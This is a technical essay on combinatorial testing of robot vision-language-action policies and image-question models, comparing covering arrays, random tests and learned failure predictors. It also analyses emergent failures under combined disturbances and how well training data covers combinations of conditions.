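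Two pairs of disturbances show emergent failures whichever rule a tester prefers. With the background changed, 85.75% of trials succeeded, and with sensor noise, 71.5% did. Even if the two disturbances made entirely different cases fail, 57.25% of cases would have succeeded under each alone. Only 51.05% succeeded under both together, so at least 6% of cases must have failed only when the disturbances were combined. The same calculation gives at least 5% for the background with the camera. Both results assume that the trials in each condition drew on the same range of cases and that the policy gives repeatable results. Both shortfalls are at least about three times the sampling error.

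These are failures of order two, at least if all background changes count as one factor. The 5% and 6% are minimums. For the other 13 pairs, the rates either are compatible with no emergent failures or fall short by too little to tell whether there are any.

### Stacking up more disturbances

Experiments with more than two disturbances show large losses, but the cause is harder to trace. In 20 simulated tasks, *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) varied 14 factors, including the mass and friction of objects, which a camera cannot see. Individual factors cut the success of five policies by 30% to 50%, and several factors together cut it by more than 75%. Two independent disturbances that each halve the success rate would together cut it by 75%, so losses this large can occur without any interaction between factors.

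In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 12 VLAs on combinations from a much larger set of disturbances. The set has 33 adjustable properties, such as the camera's distance or the size of the target object, grouped into 11 factors in three categories: what the robot sees, where things are, and how the robot carries out its actions. The researchers kept 268 values of these properties after checking that each changed the simulation as intended and left the task possible.

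They could not test every combination, so they chose three in stages. They first ran each of the 268 values alone in 18 scenarios on π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, the two models that did best on undisturbed tasks. This showed which values lowered performance most and which produced the largest gap between the two models. Next, they tried all seven ways of choosing one or more categories and kept one choice with one category, one with two and one with three.

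Within each chosen set of categories, they started with the least damaging factor from each category and added the others one by one, from least to most damaging. This produced 15 candidate combinations. They discarded any that reduced both models to zero and, for each number of categories, kept the combination that damaged both models most.

The damage score was the harmonic mean of the two models' performance losses, which stays low unless both losses are large. If a combination removes 90% of one model's performance and 10% of the other's, the harmonic mean is 18%, whereas the ordinary mean is 50%.

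Xiao and colleagues tested all 12 models on the three combinations in 270 scenarios, with 50 rollouts for each. In about half of the rollouts, the disturbances could change during the task. The R-Score measures how much of its undisturbed performance a model keeps, so 100 means no loss.

| Categories | Disturbances in the combination | Mean R-Score |
|---|---|---|
| One | action noise, the robot's starting state | 16.5 |
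| Two | action noise, image shift, object size, vertical camera change | 8.5 |
| Three | action noise, image shift, object size, background, light direction, blocked parts of the image, colour of the placed object, image noise | 2.9 |

The fall from 16.5 to 2.9 doesn't establish that disturbances from different categories make each other worse, because the number of disturbances also rises, from two to four to eight. If each extra disturbance removed about a quarter of the remaining successes, the decline would be similar without any interaction. The larger combinations also don't just add disturbances to the first, because only the first changes the robot's starting state. At its worst setting, that disturbance alone left the two reference models with an average R-Score of 13.6.

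Some models did better on the combination with more disturbances. GR00T 1.5 scored 14.1 with two disturbances and 17.6 with four. But X-VLA scored 52.4 with two, the best result in the test, and 3.5 with four. Performance therefore depends on which disturbances are combined as well as how many.

Xiao and colleagues chose the combinations because they were damaging, so the scores do not represent performance under a typical mixture of disturbances. The 12 models also succeeded in only 22.3% of the undisturbed scenarios on average, which leaves few successes to lose. The researchers did not run the 12 models on each disturbance alone at the same settings, so the results cannot be compared with any of the three prediction rules. The experiment shows that current VLAs do badly under these mixtures, but not how many of the disturbances it takes to cause a failure.

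### The same 400 cases, alone and together

To find emergent failures directly, a tester has to run the same cases under each disturbance alone and under all of them together. Sawada and Kasahara did this with their LIBERO-CTRL benchmark. They tested every policy on the same 400 cases, using ten randomly chosen starting states for each of the 40 LIBERO tasks.

The six kinds of disturbance, called axes, are camera position, lighting, the robot's starting pose, sensor noise, errors in carrying out the robot's actions, and a paraphrased instruction. Each case has a fixed setting for each axis. For example, the third starting state of a task always comes with the third camera setting, the third lighting setting and so on. The policy attempts each case seven times, once with each disturbance alone and once with all six together at those same settings.

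There are three levels of severity. For the five axes other than language, Sawada and Kasahara divided each change by a scale for that parameter and combined the results into one distance,

r = √(u₁² + u₂² + …),

where each u is a scaled change. They set r to 2, 4 or 8. At r = 8, the camera could move 27.9° around the scene if the whole disturbance went into that one parameter, or 51 cm in distance, or by smaller amounts in several directions at once. Paraphrases have no such scale. They change individual words at the lowest level, phrase structure at the middle level and the whole form of the sentence at the highest.

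Sawada and Kasahara tested six policies, ranging from PredVLA (0.68 million parameters) to OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA (7.54 billion). At each severity, they ran each policy 400 times in each of seven conditions, six with a single disturbance and one with all six. This makes 2,800 rollouts per severity and 8,400 per policy, plus 2,000 undisturbed rollouts.

#### Separating overlap from new failures

Sawada and Kasahara compare three rates. S_indep is the product of the six success rates under single disturbances, so it is the multiplication rule. S_conj is the share of cases that succeed under all six disturbances individually. S_sim is the share that succeed when all six act together. The difference between the measured rate and the multiplication rule then splits into two parts:

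S_sim − S_indep = (S_conj − S_indep) + (S_sim − S_conj) = D + I.

D measures whether the same cases are vulnerable to several disturbances, and I measures what changes when the disturbances act together. In the earlier example, where the same 20 kitchens fail under each disturbance alone and another 16 fail only when both act together, S_indep is 64%, S_conj is 80% and S_sim is 64%. D is +16 points and I is −16 points, so the total difference is zero.

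D was positive at every severity for five of the six policies. The sixth, PredVLA, almost always failed under paraphrases alone, which left almost no successes to analyse. A positive D is consistent with some cases being more fragile than others, but part of it may come from the formula, which uses the product rule without the correction for undisturbed failures described earlier. OpenVLA-OFT fails 3.3% of undisturbed rollouts, so its D would be +14.9 points even if the disturbances did nothing and the same cases failed every time. Sawada and Kasahara report a smaller D for OpenVLA-OFT at the lowest severity, +4.6 points.

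Emergent failures and compensated successes can also cancel out in I, because they move it in opposite directions. Sawada and Kasahara therefore count the two separately, each as a share of the 400 cases. The sum of these shares is the share of cases in which the policy succeeds under all six individually or under all six together, but not both.

| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Changed outcomes | I, in points (95% interval) |
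|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, middle | 13.5% | 13.75% | 27.25% | +0.25 (−6.0 to +6.5) |
| UniVLA, lowest | 16.5% | 12.5% | 29.0% | −4.0 (−10.0 to +2.25) |
| VLA-JEPA, lowest | 9.75% | 8.75% | 18.5% | −1.0 (includes zero) |
| π0.5, middle | 20.25% | 13.25% | 33.5% | −7.0 (−13.5 to −0.5) |
| VLA-JEPA, middle | 22.75% | 11.75% | 34.5% | −11.0 (−19.5 to −2.75) |

OpenVLA-OFT at the middle severity shows cancellation most clearly. When all six disturbances were applied together, 54 cases that had survived each one separately failed, and 55 cases that had failed under at least one succeeded. These changes nearly cancel in the average, so a tester who looked only at averages would conclude that combining the disturbances had no effect beyond their separate effects. The share of changed outcomes is largest for VLA-JEPA, at 34.5%. Among the conditions where I is statistically indistinguishable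 from zero, it is largest for UniVLA, at 29.0%.

When Sawada and Kasahara kept only the cases that a policy completed without disturbances, the rates of emergent failures and compensated successes barely changed in almost all conditions. The results are therefore not a side effect of cases that the policies could never complete.

#### What the 75% figure means

At the lowest severity, VLA-JEPA failed 13% of cases under all six disturbances, and 75% of those failures were emergent. The reported percentages are enough to work out the counts for all 400 cases:

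| | Succeeded under all six together | Failed under all six together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded under each disturbance alone | 313 | 39 | 352 |
| Failed under at least one alone | 35 | 13 | 48 |
| Total | 348 | 52 | 400 |

The 75% is 39 of the 52 failures in the middle column. The share is high partly because few cases failed under any single mild disturbance. The rows show that cases that had succeeded under each disturbance alone failed 11% of the time under all six together, compared with 27% for the other cases. Testing the disturbances one at a time therefore gives some warning of which cases will fail under all six, but it misses most of them.

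The compensated successes are more surprising. Of the 48 cases that failed under at least one disturbance alone, 35 (73%) succeeded under all six together.

### How much of this is chance?

VLA-JEPA, π0.5 and SmolVLA choose their actions partly at random, so they can produce emergent failures and compensated successes even if the disturbances have no effect.

Suppose a policy has a 5% chance of failing any rollout, whatever the conditions. Its chance of succeeding in all six single-disturbance rollouts of a case is 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. In about 25% of cases, it fails at least one of the six and succeeds in the seventh, which counts as a compensated success. In about 4%, it succeeds in all six and fails the seventh, which counts as an emergent failure. Across 400 cases, we would therefore expect about 101 compensated successes and 15 emergent failures even though the disturbances have no effect.

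Sawada and Kasahara repeated the full 8,400 rollouts for each of these three policies with new random seeds. The share of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 percentage points and the share of compensated successes by at most 2.75. For π0.5 at the middle severity, emergent failures went from 20.25% to 18.5%, and compensated successes from 13.25% to 15.5%. They take this as evidence that the policies' randomness alone does not explain the pattern.

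But stable shares do not rule out chance. The harmless disturbances in the example above would also produce about 15 emergent failures in each run, but on average fewer than one case would be an emergent failure in both. Sawada and Kasahara recomputed the overall shares from each run. Counting how many of the 81 emergent failures of π0.5 in the first run were among the 74 in the second would separate chance from a real effect.

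The repeat runs showed that the smaller differences between the two kinds of change are unreliable. For π0.5 at the middle severity, the value of I moved from −7 points to −3. For SmolVLA at the same severity, an apparent gain of 5.5 points from combining the disturbances was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The results for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA are better evidence because these policies do not sample their actions. Jiang and colleagues found that repeats in LIBERO on the same machine were identical, so randomness between runs is unlikely to explain the two policies' 27.25% and 29.0% rates of changed outcomes. The 34.5% and 75% figures, both from VLA-JEPA, need more caution.

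Even a deterministic policy can be so close to failing that any small change changes the result, as in Jiang and colleagues' comparison of two processors. A compensated success could therefore mean that one disturbance offset another, as when a shifted camera compensates for a shifted arm, or that the robot had only just missed its grasp and any further change would have given it another chance. Sawada and Kasahara did not include a control with a trivial change, such as an imperceptible difference in brightness, which would show how often such a change alone flips the outcome.

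### Judging the three premises

A covering array's guarantee holds only if each failure depends on a few factors, those factors trigger it whatever the values of the others, and a test gives the same result each time. The last condition fails for policies that sample their actions, as the previous section described. The matched cases provide new evidence on the first two.

The evidence on how many factors it takes to cause a failure is incomplete. At the lowest severity, 87 of VLA-JEPA's 400 cases failed in at least one of the seven rollouts. One disturbance was enough in 48 of them (55%), including any that would also have failed undisturbed. That share is within the range in the software records, where one factor triggered 17% to 68% of failures. The other 39 cases needed at least two disturbances, and some may have needed all six, unless their outcomes were due to chance. In software,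 most failures that need more than one factor need only two or three, but no equivalent count exists for these 39 cases.

At higher severities, a single disturbance is often enough to make a policy fail. UniVLA succeeded in only 3.8% of cases under the most severe camera changes, but in 88.8% under the most severe lighting changes. One-factor tests would reveal the camera problem immediately. Almost any covering array would reveal it too, but so many rows would fail because of the camera changes that they would hide any other problems.

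Compensated successes are direct evidence against the premise that nothing masks a failure. In 55 of OpenVLA-OFT's 400 cases at the middle severity, at least one disturbance caused a failure by itself, but the robot succeeded when all six disturbances were applied together. Whether the other disturbances offset the first or merely nudged the robot out of a near miss matters little to a tester, because either way the test passed with the triggering level present.

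An average row of the 28-row kitchen array disturbs nine of the twelve factors, so it is closer to the all-six condition than to a single disturbance. A tester who ran only such rows could miss weaknesses that appear when just one factor changes. Adding the 36 tests that change one factor from the default would cover those weaknesses at the tested levels, but it would more than double the size of the array.

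The same results show why one-factor tests are not enough. All 54 of OpenVLA-OFT's emergent failures at the middle severity came from cases that had passed every one-factor test. Wan and Wang found such failures outside robotics too, in models that answer questions about photographs.

### An experiment that would measure the order of failures

No published experiment appears to have measured how many disturbances it takes to make a robot policy fail. Sawada and Kasahara acknowledge that their test of all six disturbances together cannot show which smaller group causes a change, and that finding out would take targeted tests of combinations.

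The direct way is to run every case with every subset of the six disturbances. Each disturbance is either absent or present at the setting already assigned to that case, so there are 2⁶ = 64 subsets.

| Disturbances present | Subsets | Rollouts for 400 cases | Already in LIBERO-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | yes, among the undisturbed rollouts |
| 1 | 6 | 2,400 | yes |
| 2 | 15 | 6,000 | no |
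| 3 | 20 | 8,000 | no |
| 4 | 15 | 6,000 | no |
| 5 | 6 | 2,400 | no |
| 6 | 1 | 400 | yes |
| Total | 64 | 25,600 | |

That is 25,600 rollouts per severity for one policy, compared with LIBERO-CTRL's 2,800. At 20 seconds per rollout, they would take about six days on one copy of the simulator, or under an hour and a half on 100 copies. Testing all six policies at all three severities would take about a day on 100 copies, which a research group with a modest cluster could easily run.

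The order of a failure is then the size of the smallest subset that makes the case fail. Suppose a case fails whenever the camera has moved and the images are noisy. It would fail in the 16 subsets that contain both disturbances and succeed in the other 48, so its order is two. Another case might fail only when all six disturbances are present, so its order is six. These two cases look identical in LIBERO-CTRL because both succeed under each disturbance alone and fail under all six together. A strength-two array can find the first failure but may miss the second.

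Counting the cases by order would produce a table like the one Kuhn and colleagues assembled for software. If combinations of two or three disturbances accounted for 95% of the failures, testers would have some reason to trust arrays of strength two or three for this kind of policy. If the failures were spread across orders up to six, no array with a practical number of rows could be guaranteed to find them all.

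The same data would measure masking. In the camera and noise example, all 16 subsets that contain both should fail. If four of them succeed, other disturbances are hiding the failure in a quarter of the subsets. The researchers could report this share for triggers of each size, and a tester could use it to decide how many rows should contain each combination.

OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA would be the best policies to start with, because they don't sample their actions and so need only one rollout per subset. Policies that do sample would need several runs of each subset, and five runs would bring the total to 128,000 rollouts per severity. The researchers would also have to define failure by a threshold, such as failing at least three of the five runs. For either kind of policy, a few reruns with trivial changes would show how many failures no list of factors could explain.

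A smaller version would trace only the emergent failures that Sawada and Kasahara have already found. For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle severity, running the 56 missing subsets on 54 cases would take 3,024 rollouts, about as many as LIBERO-CTRL used at that severity. This would show the order of those 54 failures, but it would miss cases where two disturbances cause a failure and a third hides it, if the policy succeeded under all six. Such failures are among the most important for judging a covering array.

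Even the full experiment would give the order of failures only relative to these six axes. A failure that occurs only when the camera is both farther away and at a different angle would count as order one here, but as order two in the twelve-factor kitchen, which lists distance and angle separately.

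## Do covering arrays find more failures than other uses of the same trials?

A laboratory with 28 rollouts to run could use the pairwise array for the kitchen, 28 random kitchens, or the 28 harshest kitchens it can set up. Only the array is certain to contain every pair of levels, but it won't necessarily find the most failures. Researchers have compared arrays with random tests on ordinary software, and with several other ways of choosing tests on models that answer questions about photographs. No published study appears to have made such a comparison on a robot policy.

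### Random tests in software

With four levels per factor, 28 random rows contain a particular pair of levels with probability 1 − (15/16)²⁸, or 84%, while the array always contains it. If the pair makes the system fail every time, the array is therefore 16 percentage points more likely to find the failure.

The array's advantage shrinks when the pair causes failure only some of the time. A pair appears 1.75 times on average in both designs, and the array only spreads these appearances more evenly across pairs. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure, averaged over all the kitchen's pairs.

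| Chance that the pair causes a failure | 28-row array | 28 random rows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 50% | 66% | 59% |
| 20% | 31% | 30% |
| 10% | 17% | 16% |

The advantage also depends on the number of factors. Arcuri and Briand (2012), in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing*, proved that when no constraints link a system's features, random testing becomes more effective as features are added and converges towards the effectiveness of combinatorial testing. More factors need a longer array, and a random set of the same length then misses fewer combinations.

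In *Random vs. Combinatorial Methods for Discrete Event Simulation*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei compared covering arrays with random tests for factors with four levels. Their generator covered all pairs of levels across ten factors in 30 tests, while 30 random tests covered 84.6% of the pairs. For 25 factors, the generator needed 39 tests, and 39 random tests covered 92.1%. But random testing needed roughly two to six times as many tests as the array to cover every combination.

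Random tests are also useful when the budget is too small for a covering array of the strength a tester wants. Arcuri and Briand point out that random tests still have a minimum probability of finding a fault of any order. For example, a tester can calculate before running 28 random kitchens that they have a 10% chance of including a given four-way combination.

Constraints can reverse the comparison. Suppose a robot may move at full speed only if ten marked places on the counter are all empty. Those places have 1,024 valid arrangements at low speed but only one at full speed, so a random valid kitchen tests full speed with probability 1/1,025, and 28 such kitchens have about a 3% chance of including a full-speed test. Each additional place roughly halves that chance. A covering array always includes a full-speed test. Arcuri and Briand found that random testing can do arbitrarily worse than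 covering arrays when features constrain each other.

Kuhn and colleagues also compared how many failures the two methods found in Simured, a program that simulates the network between a parallel computer's processors. The failures were deadlocks, in which messages block each other indefinitely. Simured's 14 settings have about 31 million combinations. The researchers ran each array with five different amounts of network traffic and compared it with eight random sets of the same size.

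| Strength | Tests | Deadlocks found by the array | Average found by random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 161 | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 752 | 14 | 10.1 to 13.3 |

They found the differences at strengths two and four statistically significant. They suggest that the random tests did better at strength two because those tests contained more four-way and five-way combinations. But they reused the same array for all five amounts of traffic, so each row of the table comes from a single array. About 2% of configurations deadlock, and at that rate more than half of all random sets of 28 tests would also find no deadlocks. The 14 deadlocks at strength four are also within the normal variation for 752 random tests. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for either method.

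### Every combination for 1,500 questions

Wan and Wang had a better basis for comparison in *M3-Test* because they ran every combination first and then replayed smaller test sets on the stored results. They gave four models (BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL) 1,500 questions about photographs from three public collections. Each model answered each question 441 times, for a total of 2.6 million answers: once undisturbed, 20 times with a disturbed image, 20 times with a disturbed question, and 400 times with both disturbed. A program accepted answers that matched a reference, and a small language model judged the rest.

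For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly without disturbance and under each of the 40 single disturbances. Any remaining failure therefore required the image and text disturbances together.

| Model | Questions kept | Combined tests that failed | Questions that failed at least one combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.05% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 0.30% | 21.3% |
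| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 0.51% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 0.42% | 25.8% |

Qwen2.5-VL failed about one combined test in 200, but more than a quarter of the questions had at least one failure in their 400 combined tests. If the same number of failures had been spread randomly across questions, 87% would have had at least one. The failures were instead concentrated in fragile questions, which had about seven each.

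### What 25 tests per question found

Wan and Wang then measured how many of the affected questions a tester would find with only 25 combined tests per question. For the first method, they built 64 pairwise arrays, with the kind and strength of each disturbance as separate factors. The second method ran the strongest disturbances first, starting with the 25 tests that have both disturbances at full strength. The third ranked the 400 conditions by how often they had made the other three models fail on a separate set of images.

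| Model | Random tests | Pairwise arrays (average) | Strongest first | Order learned from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 45.7% | 51.3% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.3% | 55.4% | 67.5% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43.2% | 52.7% | 65.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 43.7% | 57.1% | 67.7% | 80.2% |

The arrays did better than random tests for every model. Each array contains all 25 pairings of an image disturbance with a text disturbance, whereas 25 random tests miss about nine of them. But the arrays' figures also include some strongest-first tests, which improved their results. When a row repeated an input the model had already answered, such as a question that the typing-error program had left unchanged, the replay skipped it and eventually filled the gap with the strongest remaining condition. This probably happened often, since 42% of all the listed inputs were repeats.

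Like the arrays, the strongest-first method tests each of the 25 pairings once, so its lead over them comes from the strengths it uses. A pairwise array has to combine every image strength with every text strength, so only one, two or four of its 25 rows have both at full strength. Most of the other rows test milder disturbances, which cause fewer failures. The array ignores the order of the four strengths, although failures are concentrated at the strong end.

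The guarantee does not help much here either, because failures like the earlier one with blur and scanner errors have order four, and a strength-two array includes them only by luck. The 64 arrays therefore gave very different results. For Qwen2.5-VL, the worst array found 41% of the affected questions and the best found 61%, while strongest-first testing found 65%.

The learned order improved on strongest-first testing by 14.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 12.6 for Qwen3-VL. For BLIP-2, which had only 89 affected questions, the gain was small enough to be chance. With ten tests, the learned order found about 70% of the affected questions for the Qwen models, compared with about 30% for strongest-first. The ten-test comparison overstates the learned order's advantage, because strongest-first broke ties by name, so its first ten tests probably covered only two of the five kinds of image disturbance.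 By 200 tests, the methods' results had converged.

The learned order also depends on results from three other models, which took 327,000 to 420,000 queries to collect, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for testing a new model on 300 questions. The method is therefore worthwhile for a team that already has complete results from earlier models.

### Failures among the questions that passed

A tester who accepts every question that passes the 25 tests will accept some that fail under other combinations. How many can be calculated for each method from the numbers of affected questions, using averages for the random tests and the arrays.

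| Tests passed | Qwen2.5-VL questions that still fail elsewhere | Qwen3-VL questions that still fail elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Single disturbances only | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| And 25 random tests | 18.6% | 16.4% |
| And a pairwise array | 16.0% | 13.0% |
| And 25 strongest-first tests | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| And 25 tests in the learned order | 7.5% | 6.5% |

If the tester runs only the 25 full-strength tests, without replacing repeated inputs, the remaining failures rise to 14.1% and 11.4%. Many of these failures occur at strengths close to those that passed. One neighbouring pair of strengths, the strongest and second strongest, exposed more than half of the affected Qwen2.5-VL questions that the full-strength tests missed. After all 100 tests in which the image and text disturbances have the same strength, the remaining failures were still 8.1% and 7.1%.

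These percentages would mean little if the failures were due to chance. Wan and Wang reran every combined failure of the two Qwen models, along with an equal number of tests on the same questions that had passed. About 90% of the failures happened again (998 of 1,111 for one model and 993 of 1,098 for the other). Of the tests that had passed, three failed for the first model and seven for the second, or 0.3% and 0.6%. They did not rerun the whole set. Far more tests passed than failed, so even these low rates could add a few hundred failures to a complete rerun, and the list of affected questions would probably change somewhat.

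Grading errors also cause some failures. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 cases in which a question's status rested on a single failed test and judged 57 (80%) valid. These were the most doubtful cases, so the overall error rate is probably lower.

### Would a robot test give the same ranking?

A VLA also receives an image and a sentence, and several kitchen factors range from mild to strong: the camera's distance and angle, the object's displacement, the number of extra objects and the shift in the arm. An array that gives the mildest camera shift as many rows as the largest could waste rollouts in the same way. A tester who mainly wants to find failures could leave out the mildest levels of these factors, though the array would no longer cover them.

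Half of the kitchen's factors have no such order, because nobody can say in advance which counter surface, object or name for the mug is the most severe. A tester could rank these levels by first running each one alone, but without a ranking, the array's equal treatment of levels is a sensible default.

Robot policies can also fail much more often than the two Qwen models, which still passed 67% and 73% of the combined tests across all 1,500 questions, including those they got wrong without any disturbance. In LIBERO-CTRL, UniVLA completed only 3.8% of cases under the most severe camera changes alone. Running the strongest combinations first on such a policy would produce many failures, all with the same known cause. The tester would learn more from an intermediate severity, at which the policy succeeds in roughly half of the rollouts.

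Wan and Wang's models always chose the most likely next word, so their answers seldom changed between runs. Three runs of π0.5 on the same scene often end differently, so ranking conditions for such a policy would take several rollouts of each. The size of the table is an even larger obstacle. Wan and Wang could count failures for each of 400 conditions, but nobody can do that for the kitchen's 16.8 million combinations, so a program would have to predict which untried kitchens are likely to cause failures.

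### Generators that learn from earlier failures

The test generator in *FATE-VLA* trains such a predictor while it tests a policy. In each simulated scene, the robot has to pick up one of seven objects, such as a carrot or a sponge, from a given position and orientation. At first, the generator proposes several random scenes and runs the one that differs most from those already run. After at least one success and one failure, it trains a model to predict failure from the scene, and it retrains the model after every rollout.

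One version gives each proposed scene the score

α · p + (1 − α) · d,

where p is the predicted probability of failure and d, between 0 and 1, measures how different the scene is from earlier ones. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.85 during the test. Suppose scene A has p = 0.9 and d = 0.2, and scene B has p = 0.3 and d = 0.9. At rollout 20 of 200, α is 0.1, so A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.84, and the generator runs B. At rollout 170, α is 0.85, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.39, and it runs A.

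The researchers tested four policies with 200 rollouts per method, repeated ten times. The table gives the share of rollouts that failed. "Most different scene" is the same generator without a predictor, and the last column shows the best version for each policy.

| Policy | Random scenes | Most different scene | Predicted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
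| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Spreading the tests out by distance gained at most 1.5 points over random scenes, and nearly all of the improvement came from the predictor. A covering array spreads its tests over combinations of levels instead, so this result is only weak evidence of how an array would do.

For GR00T N1.6, the predictor raised the number of failures in 200 rollouts from about 71 to 131, but the failures were not much more varied. The share of the robot's movement patterns that occurred in failed rollouts rose from 78.2% to 83.0%, and random scenes had already made the policy fail on nearly all of the seven objects. Many of the roughly 60 extra failures were therefore probably similar to earlier ones, like the repeated crashes from the genetic search on braking systems.

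The abstract describes a fall in GR00T's success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, but the policy did not change. The lower figure is its success rate on scenes the generator selected because it predicted the policy would fail on them. A tester also cannot list in advance which combinations the generator will run. The paper reports which positions, movement patterns and objects the rollouts reached, but the generator never varied lighting, the camera or the wording of the instruction.

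### Random scenes on a large budget

*VLATest* uses random scenes on a much larger scale. It varies ten properties: the type, position and orientation of target objects; the number, type, position and orientation of distractors; light brightness; and camera position and orientation. It generated 18,604 scenes and ran 78,604 rollouts on seven policies, which took more than 580 GPU hours.

With budgets this large, a random sample can replace a covering array. If all ten properties had four levels and varied independently, 1,000 random scenes would contain practically every three-way combination and 98% of the four-way ones. An array of strength four would contain every four-way combination, and NIST's generator builds one for ten such factors with 657 rows.

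VLATest did not vary all ten together. Its 1,000 main scenes for each of four tasks used the default lighting and camera. To test lighting, the researchers repeated each of the 1,434 successful rollouts three times with the light up to 20 times brighter or dimmer, and 61.3% still succeeded. A separate experiment did the same with the camera, and 34.0% still succeeded. Some of the failures in both experiments may be due to chance, since a policy that completes a scene once does not always complete it again. Neither experiment changed both the light and the camera, although the generator can produce such scenes.

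The paper's measure of coverage does not show this gap because it counts only how many regions of the table top the target object has occupied. The share of regions occupied was 9% to 10% after ten scenes, 62% to 66% after 100 and 100% after 1,000. The researchers conclude that the scenes are sufficient, but the score would be 100% even if every scene had the same light, camera and distractors. Counting the pairs of levels in the scenes would have shown which pairs were missing, and a tester can do that as easily for random scenes as for an array.

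A tester with 200 simulated rollouts could also combine the methods by running the 28-row array first, training a failure predictor on its results, and using the other 172 rollouts on the scenes predicted most likely to fail. Tuncali and colleagues did something similar for simulated driving, starting their search from the rows of a covering array. The 28 rows would still provide the stated coverage of pairs, and the tester would report their success rate separately from that of the scenes chosen as likely to fail.

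## Must a policy's training data cover the combinations too?

None of the policies in *OGAM* could put the wine bottle on the plate, a combination missing from their training data. Policies learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot being steered through a task. Each demonstration has particular lighting, clutter and instruction wording, so a tester can write it as a row of levels, just like a test. A tester could have found this gap by counting the pairs across all the demonstrations.

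### Measuring rows that nobody designed

Kuhn and three co-workers developed this count for spacecraft software, whose testers had not built their tests from arrays. One of his small examples has four factors with two levels each and four rows: 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. In the kitchen, each row could be a demonstration, with its digits standing for lighting, distractor, wording and camera.

| Two factors | Pairs present | Pairs missing |
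|---|---|---|
| Lighting, distractor | 3 of 4 | dim light with a distractor |
| Lighting, wording | 3 of 4 | dim light with a paraphrase |
| Lighting, camera | 3 of 4 | dim light with the camera in its usual place |
| Distractor, wording | 2 of 4 | a distractor with the original wording, no distractor with a paraphrase |
| Distractor, camera | 4 of 4 | none |
| Wording, camera | 4 of 4 | none |

The rows contain 19 of the 24 pairs of values, so their combinatorial coverage is 79%. A stricter measure counts only the pairs of factors with no values missing, and by that measure coverage is two out of six, or 33%, so anyone who quotes a coverage figure has to say which measure they used. Adding the rows 1101, 1011 and 1010 completes the pairs and brings the total to seven rows, two more than an array built from scratch.

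NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) lists the coverage of real test suites that engineers had designed by conventional methods.

| Test suite | Pairs | Three-way | Four-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Spacecraft component control | 96.2% | 91.7% | 81.9% |
| Spacecraft control | 94.0% | 83.1% | 66.8% |
| Train control | 83% | 55% | 32% |
| Six data analytics suites | 12% to 65% | 1% to 39% | not reported |

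According to *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, the spacecraft control suite had 7,489 tests. Its 82 settings have 14,761 pairs of values, and the tests missed about 6% of them, or nearly 900 pairs. A covering array could have included every pair in far fewer tests, since the two largest settings have only six values each. Thousands of demonstrations can likewise miss pairs if nobody has counted which ones they cover.

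### Combinations that are new to the policy

Full coverage is an unnecessarily high standard for training data if the robot will never meet some of the combinations. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing two data sets with each other instead. If U is the data from use and T is the training data, the set-difference coverage at strength t is

SDCCᵗ(U, T) = |Uᵗ \ Tᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where Uᵗ and Tᵗ are the t-way combinations in each set. The result is the share of combinations in use that never occurred in training. Zero means that training contained them all, and one means that it contained none.

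Suppose the four demonstrations above are the training data, and the robot then works in kitchens 0000 and 1100. These kitchens contain eleven different pairs, three of which are missing from training: dim light with a distractor, dim light with the usual camera, and a distractor with the original wording. The measure is 3/11, or 27%. Swapping the two sets gives 11/19, or 58%, because 11 of the 19 training pairs do not occur in these kitchens.

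The direction mattered when Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) checked whether the measure predicts errors. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, they trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map that a second network had learned from upright digits.

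| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs missing from the rotated images | Pairs in the rotated images missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

The last column, which a tester would expect to matter most, stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy collapsed. Accuracy tracked the third column instead, but this is weak evidence for the measure, because anything that grows with the angle would track accuracy equally well over seven angles. The correlation also disappeared when the researchers left out the map region, since the other three factors hardly change when a digit turns. A robot's training data could likewise contain every pair of light and clutter settings but have an unrecorded camera height that differs from the one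 in use.

The measure did better at picking out difficult images. Cody and colleagues called an image uncovered if at least one of its six pairs was missing from training. At 45°, the network read 18% of the uncovered images correctly and 49% of the covered ones. But having every pair in training guaranteed little, since at 90° the network read only 21% of the covered images correctly, and these made up more than two thirds of the total.

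Adding the missing combinations to the training data did not reliably help either. Further training only on uncovered images did not improve results at the steeper angles, and mixing them into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone.

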